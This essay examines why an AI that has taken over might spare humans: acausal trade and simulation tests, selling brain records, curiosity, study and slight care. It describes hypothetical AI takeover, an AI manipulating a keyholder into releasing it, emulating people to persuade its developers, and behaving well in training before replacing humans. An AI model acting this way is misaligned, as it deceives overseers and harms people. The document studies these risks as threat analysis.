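### Trade without a meeting

Some writers think an AI could have a reason to spare humans even if it never met a buyer, because it could engage in acausal trade. In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The trading partners would be humans, or beings like them, in worlds where people built a superintelligence that shares their values. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such worlds could include other branches of our own history.

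Matolcsi finds the idea easier to follow as a story about simulations. He traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom discussed a version called "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*. In Matolcsi's version, a successful civilization runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI cannot tell them from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does.

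To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators give it ten planets in the real universe if it passes, and it gets at most a server to run on if it fails.

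An AI that takes over the real Earth does not know that it is real. Suppose it gives probability *q* to being in such a test. Sparing humans earns ten planets if it is being tested and costs one planet if it is not, so it should spare them when

10*q* > 1 − *q*, which gives *q* > 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The AI may also doubt that the simulators will reward it. Alexey Turchin suggested in the discussion that the AI would put the chance of a reward at one half, which raises the threshold to one in six.

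Turchin, whom proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) describes as a Russian transhumanist, proposes "AI Easter eggs" in his *Message to Any Future AI*. These are messages meant to make an AI suspect that it is being tested for benevolence in a simulation with an unknown number of levels. He also proposes a "great universal deal" in which humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of simulations all agree to preserve one another.

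Elsewhere Turchin has put numbers on this. He thinks a young AI should give at least a 10 percent chance to being in a simulation and about 10 percent to meeting aliens, with a one in ten chance in each case that having preserved humans makes a difference. Adding the two gives

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02,

so by his estimate, sparing humans removes a 2 percent risk to the AI's own survival. These are guesses, and they include only observers who would approve. Some simulators might be looking for ruthless AIs. If the AI thought those just as likely and just as generous, the two possibilities would cancel out.

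One planet is probably too low a price as well. Matolcsi accepts that if sparing people delays the AI by a year while aliens are expanding towards it, the AI could lose up to a hundred-millionth of what it could otherwise reach. Whether humans could cover that depends on how often they succeed. If a share *s* of similar civilizations keep control of their AI, and each pays out a fraction *f* of its resources, then AIs that give up a fraction *c* come out ahead overall when

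*sf* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

If *c* is one in a hundred million and *s* is 10 percent, *f* has to be about one part in eleven million, close to the one part in ten million that Matolcsi thinks people would quite easily agree to give. If only one civilization in a thousand succeeds, *f* rises to one part in 100,000. If *s* is as small as *c*, the survivors would have to hand over everything they own.

### Soares's objections

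Matolcsi's post is largely a reply to Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares disputes the idea that AIs with a sophisticated decision theory would leave humans a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. He thinks such an AI would cooperate only when doing so better served its own goals.

Soares's main example is a person who holds the key to a locked-up AI and offers to release it in return for half the universe. The offer works only if the person's decision depends on what the AI will actually do later, so the person must be able to tell an honest AI from one that is pretending. Soares thinks the AI would manipulate the person into releasing it, and that anyone who could judge an AI's intentions well enough to avoid this could build a trustworthy AI and would have no need to bargain. This seems right, but it doesn't affect Matolcsi's scheme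 much, because his simulators can wait and see how the AI behaves instead of judging its intentions beforehand.

Soares also argued that an AI would recognize the real world, because it has vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could build and because it would be hard to fake how the stock market reacts to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans could not fool a superintelligence. In his scenario, though, the simulators have the resources of many galaxies, and the AI they need to fool is still early in its development.

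Whoever runs the simulation might just as well reward an AI for filling space with tiny corkscrews as for being kind to humans. Matolcsi answers that the AI would ask who is likely to simulate Earth just before a takeover, and that the descendants of humans are an obvious candidate. This is reasonable, but the AI's own descendants are also candidates, and nobody knows how to compare the two.

Soares also argued that a rational AI ignores threats, because giving in invites more. Matolcsi avoids this objection by making sure the simulated AI is better off for having existed, even if it fails the test.

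The most damaging objection concerns how much the survivors can offer in trade. Soares points out that being unsure whether humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in a large share of branches. You may be 50 percent sure that a coin already lying under a cup shows heads, but it doesn't show heads in half of all worlds. He suspects that whether humanity succeeds is similarly settled. If success were 75 coin flips away, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would survive, and the survivors could hardly obtain even one star for everyone else.

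Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that small accidents, such as who falls ill in a given year, must change the odds by more than that. Soares accepted that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they started fifty years ago, since different people would then have been born. But the further back the branches split, the more lost populations the survivors have to rescue, and the less reason they have to choose ours. The survivors would also bid against AIs from other branches, which might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples.

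Other commenters under Matolcsi's post questioned the promise itself. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually keep it if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the money. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self that ruthlessness is rewarded. Matolcsi replied that the AI would then have to offer more than humans, some of whom would give far more than one planet to save the Earth.

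The two sides ended up closer than they started. Both accept that such a trade is possible but disagree about whether the payment would be large enough. Soares thinks the sale of brain records to nearby aliens is at least as likely as such a trade to determine what humans go on to experience. Matolcsi regards his argument as a strong case against putting the probability that AI will kill literally everyone above 80 percent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from it. As he admits, a shrewd AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward, and one that accepted the argument might still kill a great many people while taking over.

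### What the buyer wants

A stored record of a person feels nothing, so if the AI leaves it alone, the person's welfare depends entirely on what the buyer does with the record.

Some buyers might care about humans. A civilization that kept control of its own AI might pity one that did not, and Soares imagines it giving the people it bought a small corner of its territory. They could still suffer if it misjudged what they need. Soares worries that well-meaning aliens would grant everyone freedom and a budget of wishes, and that many people would not survive this. He also mentions buyers with other aims, under whom people would "end up twisted according to how they prefer creatures to be", though such buyers might be sincerely fond of the people they had changed.

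A collector would want authentic humans and so would have less reason to alter them. It might never run the records, in which case nobody would suffer. If it ran them as an exhibit, it might keep the illnesses and wars because they were authentic. A small zoo would hardly be an s-risk, however bad it was for those inside, because it would hold so few people. A thousand people would need 3.7 billion years to live as many years in total as all humans have so far.

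An experimenter could reach that scale much faster, because it would have reason to run the same people repeatedly under different conditions. A million one-hour trials for each of eight billion people would add up to about 900 billion years of experience, roughly a quarter of all the years that humans have lived. How much of that would be suffering depends on the experiments and on whether emulations can suffer.

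An AI that sells copies of people can supply every buyer, whereas a kind buyer of ordinary goods might outbid the others. Most of the suffering would probably come from whichever cruel or careless buyer ran the most copies. A kind buyer could pay the AI to destroy its remaining copies, but would need a way to check that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that superintelligences might be able to inspect each other's minds, which would help. Paying for rescue could also teach the AI that suffering humans fetch a higher price, which would make the people it held more like hostages than goods.

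In Matolcsi's scheme the buyers are human or something like it, and he says what he would pay for:

- ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, less a deduction for everyone the AI kills in taking over
- two planets if some population survives in permanent freedom
- two planets if the AI kills everyone but runs their uploads, provided that the uploads have experiences like those of the originals
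- ten planets on top of the basic ten for improvements that he would approve of and that the people living there do not really object to

These are much better terms than an alien zoo is likely to offer. However, the tests could also do harm. If the simulated humans are conscious, every AI that fails puts a population of them through a takeover that seems real to them. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or humans without consciousness, and otherwise wants to give the victims an afterlife good enough that they end up glad to have existed. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, likewise expects simulation technology to both pose catastrophic risks and offer ways to reduce them.

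### Whether the seller would treat them well

Merchants look after their stock because damage lowers the price, but this incentive gives very little protection to people stored as brain records. The AI has to keep the data accurate, but it can run a copy to test the record or show it to a customer, then delete the copy. The original record doesn't change, so even a careful buyer could find no signs of mistreatment in it.

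Living people would show the effects of bad treatment, but most buyers would have little use for living people. About two million human generations would pass over 50 million years, and the last might have little in common with people today, so records would be more useful to a buyer interested in the species that built the AI.

Turchin points out that if a young AI keeps people alive until it has enough scanners, it will need their atoms less by then. He suggests a space station with an apartment for each person, which would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of the Earth's volume.

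Or the buyer might not accept copies as the same people. Matolcsi offers five times as much for people left alive as for uploads, but even that might not be enough. If uploads cost the AI almost nothing and earn two planets, then sparing the living is the better choice only when

10*q* − (1 − *q*) > 2*q*, which gives *q* > 1/9.

Under these terms, an AI that put the chance of being tested at 5 percent would do best to kill everyone and run the uploads. Matolcsi could fix this by offering less for uploads or more for living people, but if the AI had already decided against sparing the Earth, offering less for uploads would also weaken its reason to save anyone.

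An AI might also keep humans alive to show aliens that it can be trusted with weaker neighbours. If this took only a billionth of its resources, the aliens might not be very impressed, and if they could inspect its mind, they would not need the evidence. The AI would also need to treat people well only in ways the aliens could check. From a great distance, they might not be able to tell a contented population from one that the AI had altered to look contented.

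## Humans kept as objects of curiosity or study

An AI could also study humans itself instead of selling them to someone else who would. It might do so out of curiosity, valuing interesting things for their own sake. *Maximal Curiousity Is Not Useful*, a forum post, gives the example of a child who learns about dinosaurs without expecting to use any of it. Or the AI might treat humans as evidence on a practical question, such as what aliens are likely to be like. It could then stop once it had the answer, whereas an AI studying humans out of curiosity might go on for as long as they interested it.

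### Musk's hope for a curious AI

The best-known argument that curiosity would save humanity comes from Elon Musk. He launched the AI company xAI in 2023 to understand the universe, as Sarah McBride and Rachel Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. Musk said at the time that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI taught to be good could do the opposite.

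xAI still describes its aim in much the same way. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026. SpaceX's prospectus, reproduced by ChainCatcher, calls Grok truth-seeking and ties it to Musk's mission of helping humanity understand the universe. In January 2026 Musk wrote that Grok's goals were eternal curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator*.

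Musk explained his reasoning further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. He argued that destroying humanity would gain the AI very few extra robots, all much alike, and lose the information about how humans might have developed. He did not expect humans to control such an AI, and he called his predictions probabilities, not certainties. In August he told staff at Cursor, which he had just bought, that people would be unable to control AI, so his own company should build a technology to control it before its rivals did, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*.

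Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe, yet they have not expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. This reply only weakly supports his position, because people protect chimpanzees largely out of concern for them, while scientists have kept many in laboratories out of curiosity. Patel also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did excellent physics, so being good at discovering truths about matter does not make someone care about people.

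Musk's best point is the one about the extra robots. It resembles Christiano's remark that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a faint preference could decide whether an AI does so. But Musk's point assumes that the preference is for humans to live as they do now.

### Why interest would not protect people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity at all. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they suggest that an AI could test hypotheses and learn about the world without being fascinated by it, just as chess programs win without anything like a human player's determination.

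In their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the AI is curious. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement to their book, presents this argument and treats Musk's plan as a recent case of a common mistake. An earlier case came from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI that valued simple explanations would love humans because humans are so good at simplifying. To make the mistake easier to see, Yudkowsky and Soares replace truth and curiosity with symmetry, a value that sounds less noble.

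An AI that loved symmetry would keep humans only if it had some odd notion of symmetry on which they scored unusually well. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into objects far more symmetrical than a person, or into factories that make wheels faster than people do.

If a misaligned AI valued symmetrical people, those now alive would not be the most symmetrical possible, so it could clone whoever came closest or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them roam freely, since packing them into something like a farm would leave room for more.

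People have done much the same to chickens. They bred hens to lay faster and kept them in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs, and some meat chickens grow so heavy that they cannot walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about them, and demand for cheap eggs would never have produced it. Farming also doesn't protect chickens permanently, for the reason Soares gave about cows.

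Humans would end up happy and free only if the AI preferred them to anything else it could make from their atoms, preferred the present population to an improved one, and preferred to keep them healthy and at liberty. A love of truth or beauty, like a love of symmetry, implies none of these preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if something like humans were the most fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible.

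The farm comparison fits less well if the AI wants to know how humans live when left alone, because putting them in a farm would spoil its observations. A farmer wants as many eggs as possible and does not care how hens would behave in a forest. The AI might also want variety more than quantity. Musk made roughly this distinction when he told Patel that "scope" matters as well as "scale".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. Humans would have to compete with everything the AI could create, so being more interesting than rocks would not be enough. He also doubts that people would have a good time if an AI optimized them for interestingness. An AI that collected variety might still keep some humans, though perhaps only a small sample.

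When xAI launched, Scott Alexander wrote in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He predicted that it would scan everybody, kill the originals as an inconvenience, and run many crude simulations and a few detailed ones. Eventually it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The accelerator is partly a joke, but the rest follows from ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers often discard specimens once they have the data.

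Alexander also saw little evidence for Musk's worry about morality flipping into its opposite. He added that if goals did flip, a curious AI would come to prefer dull things and would sterilize the Earth. For someone mainly concerned about suffering, sterilization is arguably a milder failure than inverted morality, which gives some support to Musk's preference for curiosity.

### What a curious AI would find interesting

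Musk's plan also assumes that the AI would share the human sense of what is interesting. *Maximal Curiousity Is Not Useful* observes that people care far more about gossip than about how many valence electrons carbon has, although the electrons matter more to how the universe works. Giving an AI this taste would be about as hard as giving it human values, because developers would have to reconcile the interests of many different people, turn the result into a training objective, and make sure that the AI adopted it.

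The obvious mathematical substitutes go wrong. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured information by how hard each symbol is to guess, and in 1951 he estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit, because readers can guess so much from context. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

An AI that found things interesting in proportion to their information in this sense would prefer a page of random letters to a page of Tolstoy. Alexander suggests that such an AI could behave well throughout training and later replace humans with random noise.

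In his other examples, the AI passes every test its makers set but still has the wrong kind of curiosity. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could make the task much easier by emptying the solar system. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it was studying. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

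xAI has already had trouble with the truth-seeking it asked for. In 2025, after the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, the model called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, take this as a sign that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. A chatbot's outburst is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, but it does show that the company could not reliably get the behaviour it had in mind.

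Successfully giving an AI human curiosity might be worse than failing to. *Maximal Curiousity Is Not Useful* argues from fiction that humans are more curious about conflict than about harmony. An AI that copied this taste might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope, or stop ageing for only a few people to see how a society with an immortal elite develops. Fiction is doubtful evidence, because readers know that nobody is being hurt, and most people who enjoy crime novels would not want to watch a murder. But sympathy restrains those readers, and an AI could have their curiosity without their sympathy.

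Alexander adds that people could order an obedient AI to stop an experiment, but an AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to comply.

### Studying humans to predict aliens

An AI could have reason to study humans even if it felt no curiosity. A commenter on *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments*, a forum post that collected reasons an AI might have to preserve people, proposed that many superintelligences would preserve their history and simulate it to learn from their own origins what sorts of aliens they might meet. This motive requires no regard for humans, since an AI with almost any goal would have reason to learn about possible rivals.

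At xAI's launch, Musk asked why there is no massive evidence of aliens. The economist Robin Hanson argues that there must be a "Great Filter", some step between lifeless matter and a civilization spreading through space that hardly anything gets past. If the filter comes early, such as at the origin of life, an expanding AI can expect to meet few other civilizations. If intelligent species are common but usually destroy themselves later, it should expect more ruins and perhaps a few dangerous survivors. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to help locate the filter.

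The AI might need a great many simulations to estimate how likely intelligence is to evolve. If intelligence appears in none of *n* independent reruns, the AI can be about 95 percent confident that the chance of it appearing in any one rerun is below 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would therefore take about three million reruns. Sotala and Gloor note that these reruns could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout evolutionary history. Hardly any would contain humans, however, and even a rerun that started in 1900 would soon be full of people who never lived. To study the people alive today, the AI would have to start with them or with records of their brains.

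It is unclear how much the AI could learn about aliens from those people. They belong to only one species that evolved and then built an AI, and the AI could also study itself, other animals, or creatures it designed to test a particular theory. The aliens it had most reason to fear would probably have AIs of their own, so the most important thing to learn from humans might be how a species' nature and mistakes shape the goals of the machines it builds. For that purpose, the staff of a few AI companies might be more useful than everyone else on Earth.

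A commenter in the same forum discussion who had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that Vinge saw a different practical reason to keep humans: they are a kind of backup system, because they would build advanced machines again if all the existing ones disappeared. But the new machines might well have different goals, which is one of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill humans.

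### Mind crime

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious minds within its own computations. Sotala and Gloor cite an example from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI creates simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious. It puts them in various situations to learn about human psychology and society, then destroys them.

An AI could cause suffering in this way without intending any harm. To predict how a particular person would react to an offer, the most accurate method might be to run an emulation of that person and make the offer. If the emulation is conscious, then somebody hears the offer, reacts to it and ceases to exist when the prediction is finished, and nobody outside the AI would notice. This could happen even before an AI takeover, while the AI was working out how to persuade its developers.

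How common mind crime would be depends on how often a simpler model is good enough. Alexander mentions the inhabitants of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. Pollsters forecast elections without simulating a single voter, and questions about large groups rarely need a detailed model of each member. Predicting what one person would do in a situation no one has faced probably takes more detail, but nobody knows whether it takes enough to make the model conscious.

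Deleting the simulations quickly would limit how long each mind could suffer but would hardly limit the total suffering. On Bostrom's estimate of how many minds a star could support, an AI using a fifty-millionth of a star's capacity could run enough ten-minute simulations at once to match all the life-years of human history.

### What study would be like for the people studied

Humans could suffer even if an AI only observed them. An AI that wants to see how people naturally live cannot cure their illnesses or stop their wars, because doing so would change what it is trying to observe. People who remembered an AI takeover would also be unlikely to behave naturally, so the AI might prefer to simulate people who believed they were living in an earlier period. Their lives would contain about as much suffering as lives did then.

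Humans lived roughly 310 billion life-years during the twentieth century. Twelve simulated reruns of that century would match the life-years in all of human history, and 12,000 would exceed them a thousandfold. The same ratios would apply to suffering if simulated people are conscious and the twentieth century had about the usual share of suffering per life-year, even if nobody suffered continuously. The reruns would also contain a great deal of happiness, so they could involve astronomical suffering without the suffering outweighing the happiness.

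To learn how people respond to hunger or isolation, an AI would need to deliberately keep some people hungry or isolated and compare them with others who are not. Human researchers work under rules that limit what they may do to their subjects, while an indifferent AI would consider only how much it learned. This indifference would not give it a reason to make everyone miserable. Many questions, such as how people learn languages or choose their friends, can be answered without hurting anyone, and a person in severe pain is a poor subject for studying anything except pain. The AI would also gain nothing by continuing an experiment after recording the result.

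With emulations, the AI could run the same person from the same starting point under two different conditions, which human scientists cannot do. The two subjects would differ only in what the AI did to them. This is a much better controlled comparison than a study of identical twins, so an AI would have good reason to repeat it very often.

The person would remember nothing of the earlier runs, so repetition would not wear them down, but they also could not get used to anything. Since the conditions vary, most runs would not be exact duplicates, and even people who think that identical copies count only once would have to count most of them separately.

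### How long study would stay useful

Alexander expects that the AI would eventually learn all it wanted to know and lose its reason for keeping humans. He writes that scientists have occasionally created colonies of very contented rats, seen what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Similarly, after a thousand years of watching humans flourish, an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting.

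Estimates of averages become precise quite quickly as subjects are added. When a researcher estimates how common a response is, the margin of error is at most about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of subjects. Ten thousand subjects give a margin of one percentage point, and 100 million give a hundredth of a point. At 100 million, adding one more subject reduces the error about a millionth as much as it does at 10,000.

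Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity leads to a limit of a different kind. On his account, a discovery is rewarding to the extent that it shortens the description of what one has observed. Random noise is boring because no discovery shortens its description, which avoids the problem with Shannon's measure. Anything already understood is boring too. If *L*₀ is the length of the AI's description of some data before it starts, and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the lengths after each discovery, the total reward from *k* discoveries is

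(*L*₀ − *L*₁) + (*L*₁ − *L*₂) + … + (*L*ₖ₋₁ − *L*ₖ) = *L*₀ − *L*ₖ,

which can never be more than *L*₀. A brain record of one petabyte contains 8 × 10^15 bits. An AI that shortened its description by a billion bits a second would exhaust the record in about three months at most, and since people resemble one another, the next record would keep it busy for less time.

This limit applies to a fixed set of data, but a living or simulated society keeps producing more, and Musk hopes that an AI would want to watch humanity develop. How long a superintelligence stayed interested would then depend largely on whether humans could keep surprising it. They would presumably invent new languages, religions and kinds of music, but these might all follow patterns that the AI had worked out long before. People in online discussions have guessed that humans would remain informative for as little as a single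 generation or as long as billions of years, and nobody has a good way to choose between these guesses. Humans would also have to stay more interesting than whatever else the AI could study with the same resources.

Once a compact model predicts people as accurately as emulations do, the AI learns nothing more from running the emulations. It might never build such a model of an individual, because a model that predicted everything a person would do in any situation might need to be nearly as detailed as the person, and could be conscious itself. For many purposes, though, a less accurate summary would be enough. A general idea of what evolved species are like, for example, should require much less detail.

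An AI that studied humans for practical reasons might keep their brain records afterwards in case it had new questions, for example if it met aliens. It would have little reason to run these records in the meantime. Most of the suffering would then occur during an early period of heavy experimentation, and the people would feel nothing during the millions of years they spent in storage.

A curious AI could keep people awake for much longer, but only if they kept changing, because it would soon have nothing new to learn from a population held in the same conditions. It could let them develop as they liked, and change their conditions if they became dull anyway.

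## Humans kept alive by an AI that cares about them a little, or in the wrong way

An AI could also keep humans alive because it cares about them, though perhaps only slightly or in the wrong way. Slight care might be enough to save everyone's life, since sparing humans would take few resources. The quality of those lives would depend on exactly what the AI cares about.

### How little sparing humans would take

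Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate that keeping humans alive would take roughly a trillionth to a billionth of an AI's resources. Greenblatt puts keeping people only as emulations at the low end and preserving the Earth at the high end.

Nearly all of this loss comes from delay. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The table compares this power use with the loss from delay, using Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of everything reachable. The figures are based on 15 billion reachable galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the sun.

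| What the AI gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 1 × 10^-36 |
| The sunlight that falls on the Earth | 3 × 10^-31 |
| The whole solar system | 7 × 10^-22 |
| An hour's delay | 2 × 10^-14 |
| A month's delay | 2 × 10^-11 |
| A year's delay | 2 × 10^-10 |

By this estimate, starting a month late would lose the AI about 25 billion times as much as leaving humanity the entire solar system forever. Sparing people could delay the AI because the fastest possible industrial growth would ruin the climate, perhaps even boiling the oceans, so the AI would have to grow more slowly or build shelters first. Christiano guessed that the delay would be a month, but says it should be hours or days if an AI would advance as fast as Soares thinks.

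An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans could wait up to five years. One willing to give up only a trillionth could wait a little under two days, which might be enough time to scan people but probably not to build shelters for them.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole world. People spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI cared about humans even as much as people care about fictional characters, it might spare humanity.

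Delay would matter much more if several AIs were competing, because one that started a few days late might lose a large share of everything to its rivals. If a day's delay gave an AI an extra one percent chance of losing half of what it would otherwise get, its expected loss would be half a percent, or five million parts per billion. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait, and that even a patient one might never get around to saving people, since human organizations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

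### Whether slight care would be enough

Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire who will not give you $77 is meant to show that an AI may have no motive to keep humans alive even if doing so would take few of its resources. He adds that even if the billionaire gave $77 to random projects until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of a vastly larger number of possible projects, so he would be unlikely to pick yours. An AI with random preferences would be just as unlikely to pick humans.

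But humans would hardly be a random choice. Christiano notes that they would have created the AI and dealt with it, and that there are many ways a mind could come to care slightly about such a civilization, for better or worse. In another exchange with Soares, he argued that people devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, so it would be odd to feel sure that an AI would be a million times less kind. But humans are only one example, and they developed under conditions very different from an AI's training.

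An AI that cares slightly about humans might not act on it, even though a billionth of everything reachable is still 15 galaxies. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI to a shopper who likes peaches far more than apples. Unless he wants variety, he buys only peaches instead of spending one percent of his budget on apples. Similarly, the AI might like humans but always prefer an extra galaxy.

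Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of care in mind, where the AI is willing to give up a small *share* of its resources however much that share would buy. Two simple formulas show the difference. Suppose one AI values a future at

*G* + *w*,

where *G* is the number of galaxies it gets for its main goal and *w* is what humanity's survival is worth to it, measured in galaxies. If sparing humans delays the AI by a month, it loses a quarter of a galaxy, so it spares them only if *w* is more than 0.25. An AI that valued humanity as much as a hundred million stars would still let everyone die, because *w* would be only 0.001.

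Now suppose a second AI values a future at

log *G* + *ε* log *h*,

where *h* is the number of galaxies' worth of resources it spends on humans and *ε* is a small number. If it has *N* galaxies to divide, it does best by spending very nearly *εN* of them on humans. With *N* at 15 billion and *ε* at one billionth, that makes 15 galaxies, sixty times what a month's delay would lose. If the AI discovered that the universe was twice as large, it would spend twice as much on humans, while the first AI would still refuse to give up a quarter of a galaxy.

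Greenblatt thinks the second kind of care is fairly natural. He says that even people who lean towards utilitarianism probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics thought this reluctance came from a human failure to grasp large numbers, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. One of them estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead be used to perform about 10^39 computing operations, as many as all the computers that now exist would perform in three billion years.

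Greenblatt expects that if humans met aliens who simply wanted to go on living on their own planet, humans would leave them alone. A commenter raised a harder case, in which the aliens are conscious beings whose conventional morality is that everyone, including the children, should be turned into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand an invasion. If so, whether humans respect other creatures' wishes depends partly on what those wishes are, and the same might be true of an AI.

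Another possibility, between the two formulas, is that the AI gives shares of its resources to so many causes that no single share is large enough. If *ε* is a trillionth, humans would get 0.015 of a galaxy, too little to cover a month's delay.

The critic with the peaches also doubted that an AI's stated preferences would predict what it did over a long project. In his toy model, the AI chooses partly at random but favours options it values more, so that it picks option *i* with probability

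*e*^(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*u*ⱼ),

where *u*ᵢ is the value of that option. Suppose there are two options, and sparing the Earth is worth one unit less than using it. If the AI decides once, it spares the Earth about 27 percent of the time. If it reconsiders at ten separate stages and must choose to spare the Earth at each, the chance falls to about two in a million. An AI might therefore say quite accurately that it would sometimes spare people if it had to choose on the spot, and almost never do so in practice.

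Nobody knows which of these descriptions would fit a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably have some small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because outside parties would compensate it. But the motive has to favour the right thing. The critic who compared the AI to a shopper noted that an AI acting on slight preferences might prefer to make the Earth beautiful, increase obedience to the law, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. The last of these could be bad for people, because an AI that liked solving human problems would have a reason to keep those problems from ending.

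### What a weak preference would preserve

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's niceness does not lie on a single scale, so a slightly nice AI would not necessarily give people a slightly nice future. Even if an AI picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature, with enough power, might similarly remove parasites that eat their hosts alive. The phrase also has many possible meanings, and under most of them the AI would not give people the kind of future they had hoped for.

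They illustrate this with a series of futures, offered as examples rather than predictions. The amount of suffering varies greatly between them.

In one scenario, the AI has every human value except a preference for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. If people forget each day before the next begins, they are content, and only an outsider could see what they have lost. If they remember, the day would presumably become unbearable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this future is implausible because engineers who could give an AI every other value would probably also be able to stop it before it acted on an incomplete set.

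In another scenario, the AI wants to preserve humanity, somewhat as a conservationist would, but edits people to suit its taste without regard for what they want to be. The edited people might well be happy, particularly if the AI disliked complaints, and might see nothing wrong. By Greenblatt's definition, the AI would have killed the original people if it changed them drastically without their informed consent. An AI could also prefer humans who are anxious or dependent, in which case it would preserve their unhappiness too.

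An AI might instead govern by the values of the 2020s, when it was trained, and keep them in force for tens of thousands of years. Many people would be comfortable at first, but as their views changed, they would be stuck with rules they could no longer change. Others, such as farm animals, would suffer from the start because present values neglect them, and their suffering could exceed that of the humans around them. An AI that had fixed the values of 1800 would have kept slavery legal across much of the world. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, similarly warn that aligning AI with current values could lock in their moral blind spots.

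The people in the next example would suffer more directly. The AI separates humans so that they cannot kill one another, then grants each person wishes, without guidance, within a small budget of energy and matter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all but the most cautious to ruin their minds or lives. Even a small risk per wish would be enough to ruin most people eventually. If someone makes one wish a day, and each has a one in a thousand chance of irreversible damage, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 69 percent over one year and under 3 percent over ten. People who could wish their mistakes undone would do much better, although some mistakes would destroy a person's ability or desire to make that wish. Everyone would still be alone unless the budget allowed for artificial company.

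Finally, the AI may decide that bodies take up too much matter. It turns everyone into emulations, puts them in a simulated world and leaves them alone, with no protection from one another. The first people to master the simulation become dictators over everyone else until the stars burn out. If emulations can suffer, this is the example most likely to become an s-risk, because it involves the whole population and the rulers never age. The AI would not want to hurt anyone, and might consider its refusal to interfere a form of respect. A kind dictator could make the world pleasant, but people would have no remedy against a cruel one.

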